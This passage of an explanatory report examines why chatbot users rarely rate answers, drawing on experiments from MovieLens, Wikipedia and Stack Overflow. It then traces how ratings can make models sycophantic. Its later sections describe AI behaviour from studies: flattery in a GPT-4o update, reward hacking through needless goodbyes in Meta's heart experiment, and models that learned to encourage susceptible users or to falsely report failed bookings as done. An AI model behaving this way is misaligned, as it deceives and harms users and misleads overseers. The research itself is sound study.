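Implicit feedback is a good answer to the worry about quantity, but it has systematic gaps. In a third of the conversations in Google's coding chat, the programmer sent only one message, so there was no later message that could show a reaction. People who give up and fix the code themselves may not complain either. Users can also be happy with an answer that is subtly wrong, as Nam and colleagues note.

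Much implicit feedback also concerns only the person who gives it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The researchers used a language model to pick out the complaints in real conversations that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It selected only 47.9%, so by this count about half of the complaints contribute nothing to a shared default. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's decisions.

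Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from the rest of the feedback. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write two replacements for each reply that users had complained about, one based on the original request alone and one that also took the complaint into account. Using the complaint produced better training data as measured by MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, but not by WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Praise was even less reliable, since users sometimes thanked the chatbot for complying with a harmful request that it should have refused.

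Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that complaints are informative but that the usual way of scoring answers doesn't show this. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions. In one example, the altered database command deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. A large and a small model tried to repair the answers, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%. With 1,000 real complaints, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

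The researchers then had another model judge which of the two repaired answers was better, without showing it the complaint. In real conversations where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. An earlier result from Liu and colleagues fits this explanation. On conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, their automatic scorer preferred the replacement written with the complaint in 48% of cases when given the complaint and 19% when not.

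The results for planted errors are convincing evidence that users can tell a model something it would have missed. The results for real complaints are less reliable, because a model judged whether each answer had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with human annotators, on the same kind of scale as before, was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps to repair the answer that provoked it, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints make a model better at other questions. Both could be right, since a complaint that helps a model fix one answer may do little to improve its answers to other questions.

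Jin and colleagues had a small model rewrite its answers using users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. The model got better at following instructions and at suiting individual users, although the researchers found they had to filter the data for quality. In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users told the model which step of a solution was wrong, and training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated remarks were based on step-by-step marking that people had already done. Ordinary chat logs contain many reactions, but probably much less of this careful checking.

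### When is a low rate too low?

Whether 0.6% is enough depends first on the size of the system, so a low rate on a very large chatbot is no evidence that the operator has too few ratings overall. If the other regular users of Google's coding chat rated as often as the 372 in the sample, Google would get about 300 ratings a week. ChatGPT users send over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so the same rate would produce 15 million ratings a day. Hearts on Meta AI's replies were rare, but Han and colleagues still had enough of them to train a reward model.

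Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the bias that arises when the users who rate answers aren't representative. Suppose 80% of 100,000 users like an answer, and 0.5% of those who like it rate it, as do 1.5% of those who don't. The operator gets 400 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, so only 57% of ratings are positive. With ten million users, it would get a hundred times as many ratings, but still only 57% would be positive.

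An operator that only wants to compare two versions can tolerate some of this bias. If 90% of users liked a new version and their rating habits stayed the same, 75% of its ratings would be positive, and the operator would correctly choose it over the old one. But a version whose mistakes were harder to notice would also get better ratings. OpenAI's researchers report, in a passage quoted by National Review, that requests for information or advice score higher than requests to produce something, both with their classifier and in users' direct feedback. ChatGPT may be better at giving advice, or its mistakes there may be harder to notice.

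Some of the missing judgements are those of people who have stopped using the chatbot. Google's programmers were slightly less likely to return in the following four weeks if their messages had been more negative (a correlation of 0.15). The operator can see that these people have left, but often can't tell what they would have changed. Only users can rate replies, so judgements are also missing from people who never had an account, such as a teacher who marks essays that her students wrote with a chatbot.

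An operator can fill some gaps with paid annotators or AI judges, but AI judges are weakest on errors that the model needs users' knowledge to fix. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the large model as a judge, it recognised the correct repair in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, but in only 72% of cases where it needed the user's complaint to do so. Under-provision of feedback is therefore most plausible for errors that few users can recognise and the model cannot find alone, such as a wrong dose for a rarely used drug. If people asked about that drug 20 times a year and rated 0.6% of the answers, the operator would receive about one rating every eight years, and it might well come from someone who didn't know the right dose.

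## What raises or lowers voluntary contributions on rating and question sites?

We can use chat logs to measure how rarely people rate a chatbot's answers, but not to learn what would make them rate more often. Rating and question sites were short of contributors long before chatbots existed, and researchers have run experiments on several of them.

MovieLens is a non-commercial film recommender run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. By 2006 its users had supplied over 13 million ratings, but very unevenly. Nearly 50,000 people had rated *Pulp Fiction*, while more than a fifth of films had fewer than 40 ratings, too few for accurate predictions. Users left these gaps even though a rating also improves the rater's own recommendations, which is why Chen, Harper and colleagues (2009), in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, call it an "impure public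 good".

### Telling people how much others contribute

In June 2005 Chen and colleagues randomly divided 398 MovieLens users into three groups and sent each person a newsletter. One group learned how many films they had rated and the median for people who had joined at about the same time. A second group learned their "net benefit", an estimate of what they got out of the site minus their time and effort, and how it compared with the average. The control group got only facts about their own taste in comedies.

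In the following month, people who had learned that they were below the median rated 530% more films than in the month before. This increase was significantly larger than the change among light raters in the control group, and the message raised the total number of ratings, so there is good evidence that the comparison encouraged light contributors. People who had learned that they were above the median rated 62% fewer films, but there is little evidence that the comparison discouraged them. People who have just rated a lot of films often rate fewer the next month anyway, and the drop did not differ significantly from the change among heavy raters in the control group.

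In the group that received the net-benefit message, users who learned that they got more out of MovieLens than average supplied 94% of the group's new entries in the film database. Checking or adding an entry took about 90 seconds and did almost nothing for the user doing it. Users with average scores mostly rated popular films, which helped the raters themselves.

The 398 participants volunteered from among 1,966 people invited, and they had already rated more films than those who declined. The experiment therefore shows how to get more from people who contribute a little, but it provides much less evidence about people who contribute nothing. It also followed participants for only a month.

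### Having an audience

In October 2005, the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia on the mainland. Editors elsewhere could still contribute, but they had lost many of their readers and fellow editors. Zhang and Zhu (2011) report in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* that these editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. By contrast, Olson's argument that larger groups do worse at providing public goods suggests that contributors should do no less when their group shrinks.

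Zhang and Zhu attribute the fall to social benefits, meaning that people enjoy contributing more when more people are around to benefit or respond. In support, they found that editors who valued these benefits more cut back more. Part of the fall could also have come from altruists, who have less reason to write for fewer readers, and from editors who improve other people's drafts, who have less to do when there are fewer drafts. None of these explanations fits a contributor who cares only about their own share of the benefit. The result shows that a large audience encouraged contributions, but not that Chinese Wikipedia had enough of them before the block.

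A much smaller social signal, an anonymous upvote, also has some effect. In the Stack Overflow experiment reported in *Good Question!*, researchers picked new questions at random between June and October 2022. They gave one or two upvotes to questions from 6,719 users and none to questions from another 16,137. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the upvoted users had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others, and 28.8% had asked another question, compared with 27.1%. A second upvote had no detectable extra effect. After twelve weeks, the effect on asking had disappeared, but upvoted users were still 6.4% more likely than the others to have answered a question, down from 12.9% at four weeks.

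An upvote also moves a question up Stack Overflow's rankings, where more people see it. Among users whose question had no answer yet, an upvote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points. The researchers estimate that these extra answers explain at most a fifth of the upvote's effect on asking but perhaps two-thirds of its effect on answering. Much of the apparent response to appreciation may therefore come from users helping others after receiving help themselves.

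About a third of the intended sample dropped out, mainly because users or moderators deleted questions, and the control group lost more people than the upvoted groups. Under the worst assumptions about who dropped out, the effect of upvotes on answering could be between −1.2 and 2.9 percentage points. For people who got a single upvote, the range is 0.9 to 2.8, which stays above zero, so that result is more secure. Public recognition seems to have a larger effect than an anonymous vote. *Good Question!* reviews earlier experiments in which symbolic awards made Wikipedia editors about 20% more likely to stay, and tokens of thanks from fellow editors raised productivity by 60%.

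### Why the people who rated least were the most useful

The MovieLens and Stack Overflow experiments measured the number of contributions but not their quality. Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues (2023) could check quality in *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas* because they had built what people were rating. Players collected coins, worth real money, on virtual islands. To travel between islands, they chose between two ferries, drawn from nine types that differed in speed. Faster ferries left more time to collect coins. A dashboard showed each type's average rating from players, and those who had joined the rating system could use the dashboard without ever rating anything.

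For half of the game, players got a bonus for every rating, whatever score they gave. In the main version, with 115 players, the bonus raised the share of rides rated from 35% to 70%. The ratings also became more accurate. The researchers measured each player's accuracy as the share of the variation in their scores that the ferries' true speeds explained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Accuracy averaged 0.44 for players who rated more when there was a bonus and 0.20 for those who didn't. In a simpler game, in which players pulled levers that paid out coins, the averages were 0.65 and 0.31.

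The bonus changed whose opinions went into the average but didn't make people more careful. In games where it stopped halfway, the players who had responded to it gave 276 ratings instead of 803, but these were about as accurate as before.

Generosity explained about 27% of the variation in players' accuracy in the ferry game, with players who gave higher average scores being less accurate. Dalton Conley, one of the researchers, mentions the reluctant raters' "superior skills" in UC Davis' *People Who Contribute Least in Crowdsourcing Can Do the Most*, but players' results on a separate task, estimating the number of matches in a series of pictures, explained only about 1% of the variation. People who rated without a bonus tended to score ferries too highly, and giving almost every ferry top marks does little to help others choose between them.

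Suppose a slow ferry deserves 3 out of 10 and a fast one deserves 7. Two generous players give the slow ferry 9 each, and one exacting player gives the fast ferry 7, so the dashboard shows the slow ferry ahead. If a bonus leads four more exacting players to rate the slow ferry, and each gives it a 3, its average falls to (2 × 9 + 4 × 3)/6 = 5 and the fast ferry moves ahead.

Tchernichovski and colleagues used simulations to separate the effect of the number of ratings from that of their accuracy, and found that inaccurate ratings held players back far more than scarce ones did. If every rating had been perfect, players would have been halfway to working out which ferries were faster after 20 turns without the bonus and 9 turns with it. With the ratings players actually gave, reaching that point took more than 500 turns without the bonus and about 80 with it.

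The finding applies to people who used the ratings without contributing. Those who stayed out of the rating system were, if anything, slightly less accurate when they did rate. The researchers also warn that they can't tell what motivated anyone, and that generous ratings may be less of a problem elsewhere. Money also attracts people other than reluctant experts. The players were paid online workers, and the researchers had to remove about 11% of those who met the normal entry standard because they were using bots.

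### More ratings or better ratings?

Site operators may need different methods to get more ratings than to get better ones. The ferry bonus achieved both, but an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that making it easier to rate backfired. Princeton University (2019) describes their alternative to a single click, a slider that moves more slowly the further a user pushes it towards either end. Giving a very high or very low score then takes patience, so only people who feel strongly will do it. The slider might improve a site's ratings while reducing their number.

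The MovieLens message about the median has the opposite weakness, because it counts every film equally. The quickest way to catch up is therefore to rate popular films, which already have plenty of ratings. Chen and colleagues told the net-benefit group in a newsletter that rating rare films would help others, but they found no significant increase in that group's ratings of rare films compared with the control group.

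The effect of a reward also depends on who pays it and on what condition. In *Experimenting with Incentives for Information Transmission*, Lafky and Wilson ran a laboratory market in which a person who had tried one of two products could pay a small cost to advise a buyer. When the marketplace rewarded advisers for a sale of either product, many more of them gave advice. The advice was somewhat less reliable, but the increase in quantity more than made up for this. When a producer rewarded advisers only for sales of its own product, buyers learned less than under any other arrangement. When buyers paid for the advice themselves, they learned more, but the payment could cancel out what they gained. A reward can therefore help buyers even if it creates some conflict of interest, as long as it doesn't depend on which product the adviser recommends.

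### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow shows what can happen to a voluntary site when its users get another source of answers. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
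| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

The busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 questions. June 2026 had 1,076 and July had 1,442. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a post by a blog's bot account about a query on the same database, reports that the monthly figure was below 1,000 by late October. These counts leave out deleted questions, which probably makes the early years look smaller than they were.

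Chatbots can't explain all of the decline, because annual questions had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Many newcomers had found the site unwelcoming. In a sample of 968 posts by new users that PPC Land mentions, 49% were closed, went unanswered or were voted down without explanation. But the decline became much steeper as programmers took up AI tools. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) summarises surveys in which the share of developers using these tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. *Good Question!* cites research that found no comparable drop after ChatGPT's release in Reddit's programming communities, whose members have closer ties. This fits the evidence from Chinese Wikipedia that having other people around keeps users contributing.

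A fall in questions is not in itself free riding. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot has no reason to ask strangers as well, and the old answers are still available. Stack Overflow's head of community made a similar point in October 2026, replying that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). What is lost is new public answers, because people can only answer questions that are posted.

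### Gans's case for optimism

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024) that AI can make people more willing to answer hard questions, because it leaves them less reason to wait for someone else to answer. He disagrees with the many people who fear a vicious circle in which chatbots learn from volunteers, then draw users away from the sites where the volunteers write.

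In his model, a site shows a question to one randomly chosen contributor at a time. An answer is worth V to users in general and a fraction α of that to each contributor, whoever provides it. The person who answers also gets some satisfaction or reputation, u, and pays a cost C that is the same for everyone plus a personal cost that varies. If they decline, the site shows the question to someone else in the next round, and a benefit that comes one round later is worth only δ times as much. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen contributor answers. People answer if their personal cost is below a threshold ĉ, at which answering and waiting are equally good:

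αV + u − C − ĉ = δ × qαV/(1 − (1 − q)δ).

The right-hand side is the value of leaving the question to others, which AI reduces. If a chatbot answers every question that contributors could have answered with little effort, the next person is less likely to answer the questions that still reach the site. Waiting becomes less attractive, so ĉ rises.

For example, let αV = 10, u = 2, C = 5 and δ = 0.9, with personal costs spread evenly between 0 and 10. Without AI, waiting is worth about 5.6, and people answer if their personal cost is below 1.4. If AI handles every case with a personal cost below 1, waiting is worth about 4.9 and the threshold rises to 2.1. Volunteers with personal costs between 1.4 and 2.1 now answer questions they would have left to one another. The same mechanism makes paying for answers less effective, because each contributor expects the payment to attract someone else.

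Early evidence from Stack Overflow supports part of this. Neha Sharma and Simin Li studied 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 and counted a question as novel if its combination of topic tags had never appeared before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by about 10,669 a month (13.4%), while novel ones rose by about 1,672 (3.9%), according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*. At least at first, people did bring the site questions that chatbots hadn't resolved. But in July 2026 Stack Overflow received only 1,442 questions in total, fewer than the earlier monthly increase in novel questions.

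Gans's result concerns a single posted question and doesn't guarantee that people will keep posting questions. He assumes that users take whatever the AI can't answer to the public site, but many may just rephrase the question and try the chatbot again. He also lists ways the result could fail. An advertising-funded site that loses its easy questions may no longer cover its fixed costs. Contributors may get less out of answering if fewer readers are there to reward them, or if they dislike supplying free training data to companies. Research cited in *Good Question!* gives some support to the last possibility. Contributors to the photo site Unsplash uploaded less and left more often after their pictures had gone into an AI training dataset.

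In the model, a site can also empty because AI can answer everything that volunteers were willing to answer. Volunteers then stop contributing, but users are still better off. Stack Overflow's figures can't show how much of its decline came about this way, because they don't record what happened to the questions that people took elsewhere.

In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) propose a way to restore the step that Gans takes for granted: chatbot companies would send questions their models can't resolve to forums, which would choose which ones to publish. No money would change hands, because volunteers might resent others being paid for their work. In simulations with real forum questions, the two sides got 50% to 70% of the benefit they could have had by sharing all their information. They fell short partly because the most useful questions for training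 a model often weren't the ones that drew the most readers.

### What carries over to chatbots?

Chatbot users who tap a rating button see neither one another nor what their rating does. The MovieLens result depends least on contact between users, since the site was nearly anonymous and the comparison came in a private email. A chatbot's operator could send the same kind of message, but the median number of ratings would be a poor benchmark. It was zero in the sample from Google's coding chat, where at least two-thirds of the programmers rated nothing. Telling users this would reassure those who never rate and tell everyone else that they rate more than most. An operator would have to compare users with regular raters instead. Even then, chatbot users would lack the private reward of better recommendations that MovieLens users got from rating.

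The effect that Zhang and Zhu found probably applies least to chatbot ratings. Wikipedia editors and members of X's Community Notes, where users write and rate fact-checks, have an audience that can respond. Chatbot users who give a thumbs-up have no such audience, so a larger number of users gives them no extra social reason to rate.

Upvotes fall somewhere in between. An operator could tell a user that her report had led to a correction. This would imitate the appreciation but not the help from another person, which seems to explain much of the effect on answering. *Good Question!* leaves open whether a message from an AI product can replace one from a person.

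Gans's mechanism works only if contributors suspect that nobody else will step in, but a chatbot user may well assume that others have already reported a fault. The operator knows whether they have and could tell the user. In an earlier MovieLens experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, people contributed more after being reminded that they could offer something unique. Telling a pharmacist that almost nobody has rated answers about a certain drug might work the same way, and would direct requests to where feedback is scarcest.

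The ferry game's findings about who leaves ratings apply to chatbots more easily than its remedy of rewarding people for rating. If the people who rate a chatbot unprompted are also the most generous, its ratings will be too favourable, and rewards could bring in more exacting judges. But a player knows how fast a ferry was as soon as the ride ends, while someone who asked a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps may never find out that the answer was wrong, and a bonus for rating gives them no reason to check.

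## Can users give plenty of feedback and still make the shared model worse?

In the ferry game, inaccurate ratings held players back far more than a shortage of ratings did. Chatbot users can also harm one another with inaccurate ratings. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that cooked rice keeps for two weeks, the chatbot warmly agrees, and the user taps thumbs-up. Suppose too that the tap gives the user satisfaction worth 0.1 cents but makes future answers worth 0.001 cents less to each of a million users. The user comes out 0.099 cents ahead, while the others lose about 1,000 cents in total. If all million users do this once, each gains 0.1 cents in satisfaction and loses 1,000 cents through worse answers.

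The damage is a negative externality because it falls almost entirely on people other than the user who taps a rating. Nobody in the example free rides, since everyone contributes, and nobody captures the chatbot, since nobody coordinates or wants the result. The problem is more than a shortage of feedback, because discarding the ratings would improve the chatbot instead of making the shortage worse. One could still call it under-provision of careful feedback, since enough careful ratings would outweigh the careless ones.

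### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers.

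OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. It has not published the weights, but made-up numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, and the thumbs signal scores flattery 2 points above the correction. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the correction wins by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, although neither signal has changed.

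Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It did well in OpenAI's automatic tests before release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

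The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem. If users' immediate reactions had pushed the model towards flattery in training, the same kind of reaction would make the model look good in the test.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

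In that first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, OpenAI explained more fully and cautiously that each of the combined changes may have contributed, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. The episode therefore isn't enough to tell how much of the damage came from the thumbs signal. Some users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o, so not everyone disliked its manner.

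### Bye! Sending love!

Meta's experiment with hearts, which it calls Love reactions, gives clearer evidence because the three chatbots Han and colleagues compared differed only in how much weight hearts had in training.

Hearts looked like a sensible target. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that new users gave a heart on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The reward model trained on hearts also predicted well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts users gave.

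Each chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The researchers measured helpfulness and safety separately, on fixed sets of prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

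In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The chatbot with the highest weight overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye after every message. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Both chatbots trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

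The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, taking hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, or 280 more per million. It was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but everyone got the same chatbot, including people who wanted a recipe.

The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret because such scores have no natural zero. If the score fell by the full 0.25 points on every prompt, the usual formula for turning scores into preferences implies that annotators would choose the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. Users might not have agreed with the annotators, and some may have been happier with a warmer chatbot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding hearts made the chatbot do worse on other goals, but weaker evidence that users were worse off overall. The needless goodbyes are the clearest sign that the chatbot got worse.

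### Do people reward flattery?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, even though the sycophantic ones worsened their judgement. People seem to prefer sycophancy even after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

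Ratings of Claude show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs, distorted value judgements or delegated personal decisions got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only where users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements in ways they often regretted. Ratings can therefore reflect harm, but only if users notice it before they rate. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

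Other evidence suggests that the bias is inconsistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, as it would be if a user said that cooked rice shouldn't be left out overnight. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers, choosing the replies this model scored highest didn't make such answers much more or less common.

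### How a slight preference grows in training

Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect on the finished model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the operator optimises.

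Suppose 55% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with the mistaken claim about rice to one that corrects it. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.2 points higher (ln(0.55/0.45)). If the chatbot agreed 20% of the time before training, it will agree 41% of the time after training with a β of 5, and 65% with a β of 10. If only 45% of raters preferred agreement, training with a β of 10 would cut the rate to 3%.

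More raters with the same bias would not help, because this calculation depends on the strength of their preferences, not on how many raters there are. A few flattering answers so bad that almost everyone rejects them can outweigh many flattering answers that people slightly prefer.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that gave in to the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The replies that gave in scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot produce several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen replies were more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

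Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will take agreement for accuracy. Users rate answers to their own prompts when they tap the thumbs buttons, whereas paid annotators often judge replies to other people's questions.

### How far is this like pollution?

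A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up enjoys the flattery but bears little of the damage the rating does, much as a driver gets the whole benefit of a journey but breathes only a tiny share of the fumes. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users thought a model that adapts to people who want validation might come to respond the same way to everyone else.

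But unlike smoke from cars, the harm from ratings does not grow when users give twice as many with the same bias. The example of the million users simplified this by assuming that every tap did the same amount of harm. In practice, a user who stops rating improves the average only if their ratings were worse than other people's. Asking everyone to rate less would therefore achieve little. A careful rating does some good, whereas no car journey removes fumes from the air.

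Ratings also differ from smoke because they change a chatbot only if its operator trains on them, whereas smoke reaches people's lungs without anyone's permission. Meta produced three different chatbots from the same heart ratings. The operator is therefore much more responsible for the result than any user. It can also undo the damage quickly, as OpenAI did in about a day, although it can't undo what people did on the model's advice.

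Drivers mostly harm other people, but a user who approves of a wrong answer about rice may well be the first person it harms. Economists call harm that people do to their future selves an *internality*. To give better feedback, users would have to resist something they enjoy, even when the better feedback would benefit them.

### What discipline costs a user

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead such a user must look. In the model, a reflective part of the mind decides whether to engage with what an algorithm offers, and an impulsive part decides for how long. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but gets absorbed in a favourite singer's songs. The platform maximises listening time, so it plays the singer unless the listener refuses often enough to change its estimate of what she wants.

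Suppose a calm piece is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. If she always accepts the songs, she gets 8 each time. If she refuses one, she gets nothing this time but 10 every time after that, because the algorithm now knows what kind of listener she is. Let each item count γ times as much to her as the one before. Refusing is worthwhile if

10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ),

that is, if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With R for the value of what the user really wants and T for the value of the tempting alternative, the horizon must exceed R/(R − T). Here that is 10/(10 − 8) = 5 items. If the songs were worth 9, she would have to look 10 items ahead; if they were worth 5, only 2. Discipline therefore takes most foresight when the temptation is nearly as good as the real thing. Someone who looks less far ahead accepts every song, and the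 algorithm goes on playing them.

This threshold applies when other listeners' behaviour leads the algorithm to strongly favour the singer. If enough people want calm music and show it by what they refuse, the algorithm offers it from the start, and nobody needs much foresight. Other people's long sessions with the singer make it harder for a listener who wants calm music to get it, which is again an externality.

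A signal that takes a little effort to send helps. Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button that takes effort worth 1 to press, and the singer's songs hold her attention for twice as long as calm music. She no longer has to refuse every one of the songs to make her preference clear. She can press the button and accept them just under half of the time, so that they bring the platform no more listening than calm music would. She now gets about 8/2 − 1 = 3 from the first item instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 items to 3.5. If pressing the button took effort worth 4, it would not help.

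By being disciplined, the user in this example gives up 8 once and then gains an extra 2 per item. She receives all of that benefit because the platform adapts to her individually. If a chatbot had one default for everybody, and refusing to reward a flattering answer had a one-in-a-million chance of improving it, the same sacrifice would be worthwhile only for a user who looked about four million answers ahead. Personalisation can therefore give users a reason to be disciplined that a shared default does not.

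Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The first assumption is hard to satisfy for chatbots. A listener can tell that she is getting no work done, but a chatbot user who believes a flattering answer doesn't know that she should resist it.

### When only a few users reward bad answers

A model that personalises its answers can gain approval by giving a harmful answer only to the few users who would reward it, even if most users would punish it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

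In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to offer it within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible and had the rest reward good advice. The chatbot learned to identify the 2% from character descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others good advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. This chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

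Another chatbot had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

Ratings alone would not reveal such behaviour, because harmful answers that please 2% of users raise the average. The other 98% never see those answers, so they have nothing to complain about. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had chosen situations in which they expected trouble. The results show that ratings can produce this kind of targeting without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in products.

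Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, later found that the effect of model size on harm depends on the setting. They trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters on simulated feedback, with half of the users susceptible. Larger models exploited these users less in therapy conversations (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more in general advice (0.81) and political discussion (0.72).

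Size itself did not provide the protection in therapy, since two mid-sized models without safety training exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. The researchers then made the general-advice setting more like therapy, step by step. Larger models came close to being safer again only after the researchers called the chatbot a therapist, stated users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in how users wrote. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle cues, such as a user's wish for approval.

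We can't tell from records of real use whether a commercial chatbot has learned to do this. In 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300, and a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000. They did not test whether training on ratings had caused any of these cases.

A milder version could affect nearly everyone. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a chatbot which agrees with each user will express a wide range of opinions across all its conversations without challenging anyone. An operator that looked only at the overall mix would think the chatbot was balanced. Users who hear their own views repeated also have little reason to tap thumbs-down.

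## Do users misreport what they want in order to pull the system their way?

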